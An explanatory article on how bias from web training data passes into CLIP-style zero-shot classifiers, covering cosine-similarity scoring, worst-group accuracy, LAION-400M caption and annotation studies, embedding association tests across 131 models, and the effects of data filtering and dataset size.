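# How Bias Enters Zero-Shot Classifiers Built on Pretrained Embeddings, and How It Can Be Corrected

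## How a zero-shot classifier turns distances into labels

A zero-shot classifier sorts images or texts into categories without training on examples labelled with those categories. The user describes each category in ordinary words, such as "a photo of a nurse" or "a photo of a doctor". A large model that someone else trained for general purposes then measures how close the input is to each description, and the classifier chooses the category with the closest description.

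The user doesn't have to collect or label data, and can add a category by writing one more line of text. But the user also has little control. The general-purpose model learned from web captions in which some occupations appear mostly with men and ducks appear mostly with ponds, and those associations affect its measure of closeness. The makers of a conventional classifier can notice and counteract such patterns while fitting it to the task. Zero-shot use has "no task-specific correction stage", as Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) write in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. Whether the biases can still be corrected depends on what the procedure computes.

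### Embeddings and the training that produces them

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents an image or a text. According to OpenAI's documentation for its embedding models, the smaller the distance between two vectors, the more closely related the things they represent. The network that produces an embedding is called an encoder. The vision-language models discussed here have one encoder for images and one for text. Both encoders map their inputs into the same space, so the distance between a photograph's embedding and a sentence's embedding indicates how closely the two are related.

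The idea predates the current models. Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues mapped images into a 50-dimensional space of word vectors in *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer* (2013), and could then tell cats from trucks without a training picture of either. Frome, Corrado and colleagues matched images to the nearest word vector in *DeViSE* (2013), choosing among some 20,000 categories absent from their training images.

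The best-known vision-language model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its training method, contrastive pretraining, computes the similarity of every image to every caption in a batch, then adjusts the image and text encoders so that matching pairs move closer together and mismatched pairs move apart. OpenAI's *CLIP*, a plain-language account of the model, describes the task as picking the right text for an image out of 32,768 candidates. Training strengthens the use of any image feature that helps to single out the right caption, which can include the pond around a duck, so associations in the data become distances between embeddings.

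The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors a and b, it equals the dot product a·b (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. Most systems first rescale every embedding to length 1, which puts them all on the surface of a sphere, as Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*. The cosine is then just the dot product. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2a·b, so the nearest label is always the one with the highest cosine.

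### One classification, step by step

Suppose a user wants to sort bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The user writes one prompt per category, typically on CLIP's template "A photo of a {label}". The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, the label vector t_c for class c. This happens once, before any photograph arrives. The image encoder then turns a photograph into its own vector x. Finally the program computes x·t_c for every class and returns the class with the largest value:

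predicted label = the c that maximises x·t_c

Many systems also convert the scores into probabilities. They divide each score by a small number τ, the temperature, take the exponential, and divide by the sum over all classes:

p(c) = exp(x·t_c / τ) / Σ_k exp(x·t_k / τ)

CLIP's training learns the temperature τ and caps the multiplier 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a gap of 0.02 between two cosine similarities becomes odds of e² to 1, or about 88% against 12%. Dividing every score by the same τ never changes which label scores highest, so a high probability is not evidence that the classifier relied on the right features.

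A class often has more than one prompt. *Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard CLIP recipe, which embeds 80 hand-written prompts for each class name, such as "a drawing of a pear", and averages the embeddings into one vector.

Text can be classified the same way with a single encoder. OpenAI's *Zero-shot classification with embeddings* classifies food reviews by embedding short descriptions of "positive" and "negative", embedding each review, and choosing the label whose description is nearer. The difference between the two distances serves as a score. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark, compares embedding models with other zero-shot text classifiers, including language models that receive the labels in a prompt, and rerankers and other networks that process the text and the label together. These other classifiers don't work by comparing two fixed vectors,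 so the analysis below doesn't apply to them directly.

### The label vectors are the weights

A linear classifier gives each class c a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c, computes the score x·w_c + b_c for an input vector x, and picks the class with the highest score. Here, a fitted classifier means a linear classifier whose weights and constants are learned from labelled examples, often using embeddings from an existing encoder as inputs.

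The zero-shot rule is a linear classifier whose weights w_c are the label vectors t_c and whose constant terms b_c are 0. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes it the same way, as a linear classifier with no constant term and with weights that the text encoder generates from the wording of the labels. With two classes, the sign of x·(t_1 − t_2) determines the label. The boundary is a flat surface through the origin, perpendicular to t_1 − t_2.

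The text the user types and an encoder that somebody else trained completely determine the classifier. Researchers call the encoder's weights frozen when the user cannot or chooses not to change them.

The equivalence also explains a weakness unrelated to social groups, which is that a single vector must represent every form in which a class can appear. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP recognised typical pears 97.3% of the time, peeled pears 45.2% and puréed pears 30.3%. Averaging more prompts doesn't help much in principle, because the average is still one vector and the boundary stays flat. Their method keeps many vectors per class ("a diced pear", "a pear in a bowl") and scores an image by its average similarity to the 16 nearest, which bends the boundary so that an unusual pear can be classified as a pear. It needs no training, though strictly speaking it is no longer the rule above.

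### A waterbird on land

An invented two-dimensional embedding space shows how bias can pass from the pretraining data to the classifier. The first coordinate represents the type of bird, positive for waterbirds, and the second represents the background, positive for water. Most waterbirds in the pretraining pictures were on water, so the label vector for "waterbird" points partly towards water, at (0.8, 0.6). The landbird label vector is (−0.8, −0.6). Real label vectors are not exact opposites, but making them so here simplifies the arithmetic.

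A photograph shows a waterbird standing on land, and its embedding is (0.53, −0.85). The image encoder has registered the bird correctly, since the first coordinate is positive. The scores are:

- waterbird: 0.8 × 0.53 + 0.6 × (−0.85) = 0.424 − 0.510 ≈ −0.09
- landbird: −0.8 × 0.53 − 0.6 × (−0.85) = −0.424 + 0.510 ≈ +0.09

The classifier outputs "landbird". The same bird on water, at (0.53, 0.85), would have scored +0.93 as a waterbird. Changing only the background would therefore have changed the label.

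A classifier trained on equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background could learn to give the second coordinate no weight. By symmetry, the background would carry no information about the label, so the fitted weights would be proportional to (1, 0) and the waterbird on land would get a positive score. The zero-shot rule can't learn this because it never receives an image of a waterbird on land labeled as a waterbird.

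Fitting removes a misleading association only when the labelled data contain enough exceptions to it. If every training waterbird had been on water and every landbird on land, the usual fitting methods would have produced weights proportional to (0.53, 0.85). These weights rely on the background even more than the label vectors do, so they would misclassify the waterbird on land by a wider margin.

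Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, none of them marked "background", but the proportions in the example are plausible. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) measured similarities between images in UrbanCars, a benchmark of composite pictures that place city and country cars on city and country backgrounds. Two images with the same type of car and the same background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the car type lowered it to 0.584. The background therefore affected the similarity between images almost as much as the car type did with this encoder, although a label vector could in principle ignore the background direction.

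### Kinds of bias and how to measure them

In the bird example, the background is a spurious attribute, a feature that accompanies a class in the data without defining it. A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender or race, on which outcomes should not improperly depend. An attribute can be both, as gender is when a classifier uses it to predict hair colour. An attribute direction is the direction in embedding space along which an attribute varies. In the toy space, this is the second axis. In a real model, researchers often estimate it from text, for example by subtracting the embedding of "a photo of a male doctor" from that of "a photo of a female doctor".

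Measuring accuracy separately for each group, where a group is one combination of class and attribute, reveals a classifier's reliance on a spurious attribute. For example, suppose a classifier sorts 100 bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. It correctly labels all 45 waterbirds on water, all 45 landbirds on land, 4 of the 5 landbirds on water, and 2 of the 5 waterbirds on land. Its overall accuracy is 96%, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it performs worst, is 40%.

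The birds come from Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds from another collection. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set. An image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images mixed in the same proportions as the training set, but 60.0% on its worst group. Because that network was trained for the task, the fault is not limited to zero-shot classification.

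For zero-shot models too, average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the worst group. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public vision-language models. Three of them scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 object categories, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

When the groups are made up of people, unequal error rates are often the direct concern. Two groups can have the same overall error rate but different kinds of errors. Suppose a classifier of medical images misses 5 of 100 sick men and 15 of 100 sick women. Its miss rate is three times as high for women, but the overall error rates for men and women could still be equal if healthy women get false alarms less often than healthy men.

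One can measure unequal prediction rates without knowing the correct labels. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier predicts a given label. If it labels 30 of 100 women and 12 of 100 men "nurse", the gap is 18 percentage points. That gap alone doesn't show that the classifier is flawed, because a perfect classifier would have the same gap if 30 of the women and 12 of the men were nurses. A gap of zero doesn't establish fairness either, because a classifier could label 20 people in each group "nurse" and be right about all 20 women but wrong about all 20 men.

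*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of bias in a model's predictions. Representation bias is a tendency to favour one group overall. If a model scores the labels "man" and "woman" on pictures that hold no evidence about gender, each label should average 0.5. If "man" averages 0.8, the representation bias relative to that target is 0.3. Association bias links a group to a concept. The paper measures it as the largest difference, across all the groups and labels studied, between a label's average score for members of a group and its average score for everyone else. This extends demographic parity from one label to many. A model can have either bias without the other. For example, a model that answers "man" for every empty landscape may still give occupation labels the same average scores for men and women.

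All of these rates depend on the list of labels, which the user of a zero-shot classifier can change at any time. The classifier may often choose "nurse" when the only alternative is "doctor", but seldom when there are forty other occupations. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues warn that parity measures do not extend easily to such open vocabularies and can give contradictory results under different set-ups. To test an occupation, they gave CLIP only two labels, the occupation's name and an empty string. This makes occupations comparable, but no real user would ask a classifier to choose between those two labels.

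### Where a user can intervene

People who fit a classifier can intervene at every stage. They can collect more images of waterbirds on land, give the existing ones more weight, or change the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. Sagawa and colleagues took the last approach on Waterbirds, minimising the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. When they also stopped training early to prevent memorisation, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0%, with average accuracy at 93.2%. A zero-shot user has no training examples or loss to change and can only use analysis-time correction, which means any change to labels, embeddings, scores or thresholds after pretraining that leaves the encoder as it is.

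| What can change | Fitted classifier | Zero-shot classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples and their weights | Yes | None exist for the task |
| Loss | Yes | None exists for the task |
| Class weights | Learned from labelled data | Set through the label text |
| Embeddings | Open to transformation before fitting | Open to transformation before comparison |
| Score offsets | Learned as the constants b_c | Zero unless the user adds them |
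| Thresholds | Yes | Yes |

One zero-shot option for the bird on land is to adjust the label text. If the encoder placed "a waterbird on land" at (0.8, −0.6), averaging it with the original label would give (0.8, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling. With the landbird label treated the same way, the bird scores +0.53 as a waterbird. Whether a real encoder would place the text this way has to be tested.

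Transforming the embeddings is more direct. Setting the second coordinate of every vector to zero gives a waterbird score of 0.8 × 0.53 ≈ 0.42 and a landbird score of −0.42. This works perfectly here because bird and background lie on separate axes, but real attributes seldom do.

An offset is a number added to one label's score. Adding 0.2 to "waterbird" raises the score of the waterbird on land from −0.09 to about +0.11, just above its landbird score, so the classifier labels it correctly. But a landbird on water at (−0.53, 0.85) is already misclassified, scoring +0.09 as a waterbird and −0.09 as a landbird, and the offset widens that gap. No single offset corrects both birds, because an offset shifts the boundary between the labels without rotating it, and this boundary is at the wrong angle. Offsets are better suited to classifiers that choose one label too often overall.

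A threshold is the score a label must reach before the classifier applies it. Thresholds matter most when labels are not mutually exclusive, as when a chest X-ray may show several diseases or none. When the classifier must choose between only two labels, a threshold on the difference between their scores has the same effect as an offset and the same limits.

These corrections require knowing which direction is the background, how large an offset to add, or where to put the threshold. The zero-shot rule does not supply this knowledge, which usually comes from labelled data. Moayeri and colleagues note that nearly all methods for tuning prompts use some labels, as do the methods they reviewed for debiasing vision-language classifiers. Methods outside the zero-shot setting depend on labels just as heavily. All but one of the data-centric and algorithmic methods in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation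 Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) use sensitive attributes during training.

Lian and colleagues tabulate eleven earlier methods for debiasing vision-language models. Six need data, and three need neither data nor training. Even those three must be given the attribute to correct for. Mertia and colleagues point out that such methods rely on a person or a language model to name it, and a method given the wrong attribute cannot detect the error.

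The difference between zero-shot and fitted classification is therefore a matter of degree. An offset chosen by checking 50 labelled images is already a fitted parameter. Prompt tuning goes further by replacing the words around the class name with vectors and adjusting these on labelled examples, while the encoders stay frozen. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that need no labels but still use information about the task. Some use only the class names, while others use a set of unlabelled images or the test images as they arrive. One method retrieves images for each class from the pretraining data and averages their embeddings into extra class vectors, which it combines with the ones made from text.

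There is also a practical argument for training on labelled examples instead of staying zero-shot. In *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann and Hill fitted a simple linear classifier (penalised logistic regression) to embeddings from a small language model on 17 sentence-classification tasks. With dozens of labelled examples per class, it often matched or beat a much larger model. They note that validating the larger model's performance would take about as many examples. Their result concerns accuracy, and dozens of examples per class may include hardly any from the rare groups that bias harms. Still, a user with enough labelled examples to measure worst-group accuracy with any confidence probably has enough to fit a simple classifier.

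## LAION-400M: how associations in training data become distances

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, and several freely available CLIP models were trained on it. OpenAI has not released the original CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot compare that model with the data behind it. With LAION-400M, they can count how often "nurse" appears with pictures of women, then check whether a model trained on those pictures places "nurse" closer to women. The mathematics of contrastive pretraining gives reason to expect this.

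### The score of an ideal model

Contrastive pretraining is a matching exercise. Take a caption t and N images. One image, the true match, comes from p(x|t), the distribution of images that go with that caption. The other N − 1 come from p(x), the distribution of all images in the data. The best possible guess follows from a short derivation by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. The probability that image i is the match is p(x_i|t) times the p(x) of every other image, divided by the sum of the same product over all N candidates. Dividing top and bottom by the p(x) of all N images leaves:

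P(image i is the match) = r(x_i, t) / Σ_j r(x_j, t), where r(x, t) = p(x|t) / p(x)

The model's own guess has the same form, exp(s(x_i, t)) / Σ_j exp(s(x_j, t)), where the score s is the cosine similarity divided by the temperature τ. The loss is lowest when the two agree for every set of candidates, which requires exp(s) to be proportional to r. An ideal model therefore has:

s(x, t) = ln [p(x|t) / p(x)] + constant

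The ratio inside the logarithm equals p(x, t) / (p(x) p(t)), which is how many times more often the image and the caption occur together than they would if the captions were shuffled. It does not depend on the number of candidates N.

Suppose that "nurse" is the caption for 2% of the images of women and 0.4% of the images of men, and that each sex appears in half the images. "Nurse" is then the caption for 1.2% of all images. Leaving out the constant, the ideal score is ln(2/1.2) ≈ 0.51 for women and ln(0.4/1.2) ≈ −1.10 for men. The gap is ln 5, or about 1.6. At CLIP's maximum multiplier of 100, that is a cosine difference of only 0.016.

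A difference this small can still change the label. Suppose "doctor" is equally common for both sexes, and a picture of a man in a hospital corridor has odds of 1 to 2 for "nurse" against "doctor", so the classifier outputs "doctor". If the rest of the picture affects the odds in the same way for a woman, the odds for her are 5 to 2 and the classifier outputs "nurse".

An ideal model would make this switch only when the image is ambiguous, because the ratio depends on the whole image. If a badge reads "registered nurse", the caption is likely to include "nurse", and the wearer's gender barely changes the ratio. But the ideal model also reproduces the skew in how captions describe the world. If web editors write "nurse" more often under pictures of female nurses than under pictures of male nurses, the model will tend to score "nurse" higher for the women.

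In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined LAION-400M captions that contain both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. The pronoun was female in 69% of the captions with "nurse" and male in 74% of those with "CEO". A later count found about 42 men for every 35 women in the dataset's pictures. After adjustment for that difference, "nurse" is roughly 2.7 times as common for women as for men, which corresponds to an ideal score gap of about 1 and a cosine gap of about 0.01. This estimate is crude because it combines pronouns in captions with people in pictures.

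### Where real models depart from the ideal

An exact fit would need the right score for every possible pair of image and caption. CLIP computes these scores from vectors with only hundreds of coordinates, so it has to approximate, and images with similar embeddings get similar scores for every caption. Real models can therefore apply a group's association to an image where the ideal model would not. For example, if the embedding of a photo of a male nurse lies near those of other men, it may also be too far from "nurse", even when his uniform clearly shows his job.

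Most images have only one caption, so the model has to estimate p(t|x) from other images it treats as similar. A label such as "a photo of a nurse" may almost never occur as a caption, and its vector then depends on how the text encoder generalises.

The constant is also a problem because it may not be the same for every pair. Training a model to match images to a caption fixes the scores only up to a term that can vary by caption, and training it to match captions to an image leaves a term that can vary by image. CLIP trains in both directions, and a perfect optimum in both would force a single constant for all pairs, but a real model may not reach it. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, write the relation with a normalising term that depends on the image or the text. In zero-shot classification, a leftover image term is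 harmless because it shifts every label's score equally, but a leftover label term adds an unwanted offset to that label's score. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) argues that the standard loss needs an adjustment before its scores estimate the ratio consistently, though it found that several losses gave embeddings of similar practical quality.

Uchiyama and colleagues used the ratio to train a new CLIP model. They weighted each training pair by exp(10 × cosine), where the cosine is an existing CLIP model's similarity between the image and a prompt such as "A photo of pets". Partway through training, the new model was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate at recognising pet breeds than one trained without weights, so the scores evidently contain usable information about co-occurrence. But the experiment used a multiplier of 10 instead of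 CLIP's roughly 100, to avoid numerical overflow, so it is better evidence for the order of the ratios than for their exact size.

### Who appears with which words

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, set out to label every person in the dataset. Their copy held 376 million pairs, about 91% of the original, because web links expire. An object detector drew 277 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because at that size software and human annotators no longer agreed reliably about gender. That left 200 million boxes in 108 million images. An annotator checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them.

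To label perceived gender, the researchers first used three language models that accept images to classify a sample of 3 million boxes. They kept 100,000 examples, nearly all of which the three models agreed on, and trained a smaller classifier on these to label the rest. They built a classifier for seven categories of perceived race or ethnicity in much the same way, after searching captions for keywords to find enough examples of each category. Both classifiers also had an "unclear" label. The labels describe how people look in a picture, which may differ from how they identify themselves.

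Two annotators then labelled 648 images. They never chose male where the classifier had chosen female, or the reverse, though they sometimes chose "unclear" or "mixed" where it had picked a gender. For race, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.638 between annotator and classifier and 0.654 between the two annotators, so the classifier agrees with a person about as well as another person does. But people don't agree very well, and even 0.654 overstates their agreement, because the researchers selected the images using the classifier's labels.

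Men made up about 42% of the boxes and women 35%. The largest racial category was White, at about 28%, roughly four times the next largest, Black. More than half the boxes showed no clear sign of race.

Girrbach and colleagues found that among images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words, men's share was 57% higher than in the whole collection. The share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher and that of people perceived as Black 51% higher, while the shares of people perceived as White and East Asian were each 22% lower. Dividing a group's share among crime captions by its overall share gives the ratio r, which determines its ideal score. The ratio is 3.06 for Middle Eastern people and 0.78 for White people, so the ideal score gap is ln(3.06/0.78), or about 1.4. At CLIP's scale, that is a cosine gap of 0.014, close to the one in the nurse example.

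When a caption contains a crime word, the person in the picture may be a criminal, a victim, a police officer or an actor in a crime drama. The counts don't distinguish these cases, although a text encoder might partly separate them because it processes the whole caption.

Captions also differed in tone by gender and race. An automatic sentiment scorer rated 33% of the non-neutral captions for men as negative, compared with 21% for women. Among racial groups, the rate was highest for people perceived as Middle Eastern, at 40%.

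### How well the counts predict the model

For gender, Girrbach and colleagues went on to test whether the counts predict a trained model's distances. They used words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M, and computed two numbers for each word:

- **Data:** the share of women among images whose captions contain the word and that show only women or only men.
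- **Model:** the word's average cosine similarity to a set of pictures of women, minus its average similarity to a set of pictures of men, divided by the standard deviation of its similarities to all those pictures.

They then fitted a straight line that predicts the model's number from the data's, and measured the fit with R², the fraction of the variation between words that the line accounts for. With 2,261 words and a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 over three sets of test pictures, and was highest when the pictures came from LAION-400M. Twelve CLIP models showed similar trends. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the model's number was the share of women among the pictures it generated for each word, and R² was 0.64 and 0.63. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B, so the researchers had to assume that LAION-400M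 has a similar mix to those parts.

This is the basis of their statement that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias. The percentage describes differences between words, so it would stay the same if the model doubled every association in the data or placed every word closer to men by the same amount. Only the slope or intercept of the line would change. A high R² therefore means that the model orders and spaces words much as the data do, but the model could still exaggerate the associations. Girrbach and colleagues name amplification as one possible source of the unexplained part, but only amplification that varies from word to word would contribute to it.

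Some of the unexplained variation is probably measurement error. If a word has 100 usable images, the share of women among them has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, even without labelling mistakes. Changing only the test pictures changed R² by 0.14. Ambiguous words may also contribute, since the fit was worse for a list with many adjectives, which often describe things other than people.

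Other variation may come from indirect associations. If "ward" often accompanies "nurse", and "nurse" often accompanies women, "ward" can move towards women in the embedding space even if few women appear in pictures whose captions include "ward". Girrbach and colleagues leave these associations to later work, along with the effects of the training algorithm and the order in which it samples the data.

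By the derivation above, the ideal gap follows ln(share / (1 − share)), which is steeper near 0 and 1 than in the middle. But when the researchers fitted curves instead of straight lines, R² rose by only one to three percentage points, so the use of straight lines accounts for little of the unexplained variation.

A good prediction also doesn't establish that the counts cause the model's bias. The study compared words within existing data and models, and didn't change the data to see whether the distances changed too. Other web collections probably contain similar stereotypes, so a model trained on one of them might match LAION-400M's counts fairly well without having learned from any of its images. The gender labels could also inflate the correlation, because the classifier sometimes relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. If CLIP relies on the same clothing, the counts and the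 distances share a source of error. The derivation makes a causal link plausible, but testing it directly requires altering the data and retraining the model, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did at Google.

The fit also covers only gender. The results for race were inconclusive because too few words occurred often enough with people who are not White. So although the captions strongly associate Middle Eastern people with crime words, the study did not establish how much of that association the model learned.

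### Association tests on 131 models

Comparing many models can show which features of pretraining accompany stronger associations. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) applied 26 embedding association tests to 131 CLIP models, which covered 26 training datasets and 55 architectures.

An embedding association test compares two sets of targets, X and Y, with two sets of attributes, A and B. In one standard test X holds flowers, Y insects, A pleasant things and B unpleasant things. Each target w first gets a score for how much closer it lies to A than to B:

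s(w) = average cosine of w with A − average cosine of w with B

The effect size is the difference between the two sets of targets in units of standard deviation:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

If flowers average 0.05, insects average −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.04, then d = 1.5. Dividing by the standard deviation makes tests comparable between models whose cosines spread over different ranges, but it hides the raw size of the gap. A small difference between two tight clusters can give a large d.

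Each of the 26 tests compares how strongly two targets are associated with pleasant and unpleasant attributes. The target pairs are flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, European and African Americans, women and men, and young and old people. The targets and attributes are pictures in some tests and words in others. A positive d means that the model's association runs in the same direction as one documented in people. The average d was 1.49 for instruments and weapons and 1.34 for flowers and insects. The averages for the social tests were much smaller, at 0.36 for gender, 0.25 for race and 0.01 for age, and the results varied more relative to those averages.

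The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts d from the model's number of parameters, its architecture, and the family and size of its training dataset, with a separate baseline for each type of test. The choice of dataset was the strongest predictor, while architecture and number of parameters had no significant effect. Ghate and colleagues used CC12M as the reference dataset because they expected it to produce the least bias. It contains 12 million pairs, and its makers replaced people's names with a generic token.

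| Training data | Coefficient relative to CC12M |
|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 |
| DataComp | 0.360 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 0.351 |
| LAION | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 |

MetaCLIP's coefficient is close to OpenAI's. Sarridis and colleagues explain that MetaCLIP's developers balanced a web crawl to imitate the composition of OpenAI's data, so the two coefficients should be similar if the composition of the data drives the result.

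This regression counts very different kinds of association as bias. Eight of the 26 tests concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, where a high d is harmless and may only mean that the model has learned what the pictures show. In the gender tests, a positive d means that women lie closer to pleasant things than men do. The coefficient of 0.608 is therefore an average over associations that differ greatly in moral importance, and it is not enough by itself to show that a model trained on DFN treats any particular group worse.

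The same mixture affects the paper's finding that more biased models often perform better on other tasks. The correlation was strong for instruments and weapons (0.78 overall) and for flowers and insects (0.56). For race, it was significant mainly when both targets and attributes were images (0.35), and for age it was mostly not significant. For gender, it was negative in two settings, where better-performing models placed men closer to pleasant things.

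Association tests can also be fragile. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, found that slightly rewording a prompt or switching to a different collection of faces could turn a positive effect size negative. Ghate and colleagues reduced the variance of the effect sizes by 4.8% by using pictures and words that people had rated for pleasantness. These findings don't establish whether association tests predict how a classifier's decisions affect people, which work on résumé screening tests directly.

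### How quality filtering could add bias

The makers of DFN (data filtering networks), the family with the highest coefficient, trained a neural network to score image-caption pairs and kept the highest-scoring ones from CommonPool, a web collection of 12.8 billion pairs. Models trained on these pairs do very well on standard benchmarks, but Ghate and colleagues conclude that automated filtering tends to worsen social bias.

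The derivation suggests that filtering could cause this. LAION-400M includes only image-caption pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. Suppose CLIP places "nurse" 0.016 closer to women than to men, as in the example above. If a picture of a woman captioned "nurse" scores 0.310, an otherwise identical picture of a man scores 0.294, so the filter keeps the first and removes the second. Among such borderline pairs, the filter removes exceptions to the stereotype, so the next model is trained on fewer of them.

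*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited which data in CommonPool a CLIP filter keeps in practice, focusing more on groups of people than on pairings of people with occupations. The filter excluded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured data from Western countries. Some of the groups it cut most were already scarce before filtering.

Still, the regression only partly supports a general rule that filtering adds bias. DataComp is a filtered selection from CommonPool, yet its coefficient is slightly lower than CommonPool's. CC12M, the low-bias reference, was also filtered for offensive content and text quality. Bias seems to depend more on what a filter selects for than on whether the data was filtered.

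### The dispute over dataset size

Berg and colleagues reported that models trained on more data showed less gender bias. The team ranked photographs of faces by similarity to prompts such as "a photo of a smart person" and measured how far one gender was over-represented among the top 1,000. A score of 0 means parity, and 0.2 means one gender fills about 61% of the places. Four models trained on 400 million image-text pairs scored between 0.185 and 0.233, four trained on 15 million scored between 0.206 and 0.259, and one trained on 5.6 million scored 0.292.

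The three datasets differed in content as well as size, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The score ranges also overlap. With one architecture, a model trained on 15 million pairs with an additional training objective scored 0.231, almost the same as the 0.233 of its counterpart trained on 400 million.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, held the architecture fixed and compared models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on LAION-2B, its successor of about 2 billion pairs. Each model had to assign one of eight labels to 597 standardised portraits. The labels included "human being", "criminal", "suspicious person" and several animals. For the largest architecture, ViT-L/14, the results were:

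| Group | "Criminal", LAION-400M | "Criminal", LAION-2B | Change in "suspicious person" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12.4% | 77.4% | −65 |
| Latino men | 1.9% | 71.2% | −75 |
| White men | 8.1% | 61.3% | −52 |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 28.8% | −79 |
| Black women | 21.2% | 41.3% | −5 |
| Latina women | 3.6% | 39.3% | +5 |
| White women | 2.2% | 23.3% | +34 |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 7.0% | −18 |

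Birhane and colleagues emphasise the dramatic rise in the label "criminal". Among Black, Latino and White men, an almost equal fall in "suspicious person" offset that rise. With the larger dataset, about as many of these men received one of the two labels, but more often the more damning one. Counting both labels together, the largest increase was among White women.

On the same faces and labels, the two smaller architectures improved as the data grew, while the larger one got worse. The share of Black men labelled "criminal" fell from 89% to 49% with ViT-B/16 and from 99% to 80% with ViT-B/32. Besides collecting more data, the makers of LAION-2B lowered the filter's threshold from 0.30 to 0.28, a difference larger than the cosine gap in the nurse example. Birhane and colleagues add that batch size and length of training probably mattered, and that other labels or prompts could easily reverse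 the results.

Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* that models trained on larger datasets more closely reproduced people's snap judgements of character from faces.

Ghate and colleagues compared enough models to estimate the effect of dataset size in a regression that controlled for dataset family. They found no significant effect, and they state that this contradicts Berg and colleagues. Their sample includes 29 models trained on different-sized English subsets of LAION-5B, which come closer to isolating the effect of size than anything in the nine-model study.

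That makes it unlikely that more data reliably reduces bias, but it doesn't show that size never matters. Several of the families exist in only one size, so the estimate depends on the few that vary. The regression also averages the effect of size over all 26 tests, which could hide effects in opposite directions. Its fit improved when the effect was allowed to differ by type of test. None of the tests measured the gender balance of search results or the use of the label "criminal", which were the outcomes in the earlier studies.

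The derivation may explain how the findings fit together. Adding more pairs from the same source leaves the ratios p(x|t)/p(x) unchanged and lets the model estimate them more precisely. A larger model should then reproduce the associations in its data more faithfully, whether harmless or offensive, which would fit the increasingly human-like judgements in the study by Wolfe and colleagues. Adding pairs from a new source, or through a different filter, changes the ratios, and the bias can increase or decrease.

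## Google's rebalanced CLIP models: correcting bias during pretraining

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google tested whether associations in the data cause a model's bias by training more than 150 CLIP-style models on one billion image-text pairs each. Some models got ordinary web data, and others got a version in which the researchers had largely removed the correlation between gender and occupation. The study was the first large test of data balancing for this kind of model.

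### Defining the two biases

Representation bias and association bias can be measured in the training data as well as in a model's predictions. Suppose every image-text pair carries marks for sensitive attributes and for concepts. The mark s_k is 1 if the pair shows a member of group k, such as women, and 0 otherwise. The mark y_r does the same for concept r, such as nursing. E stands for the average over the dataset, and π_k is the share of examples that the developers want group k to have. The data then have two biases:

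representation bias = max_k |π_k − E[s_k]|

association bias = max_{k,r} |E[y_r | s_k = 1] − E[y_r | s_k = 0]|

The max means that only the largest gap counts, across all groups and concepts.

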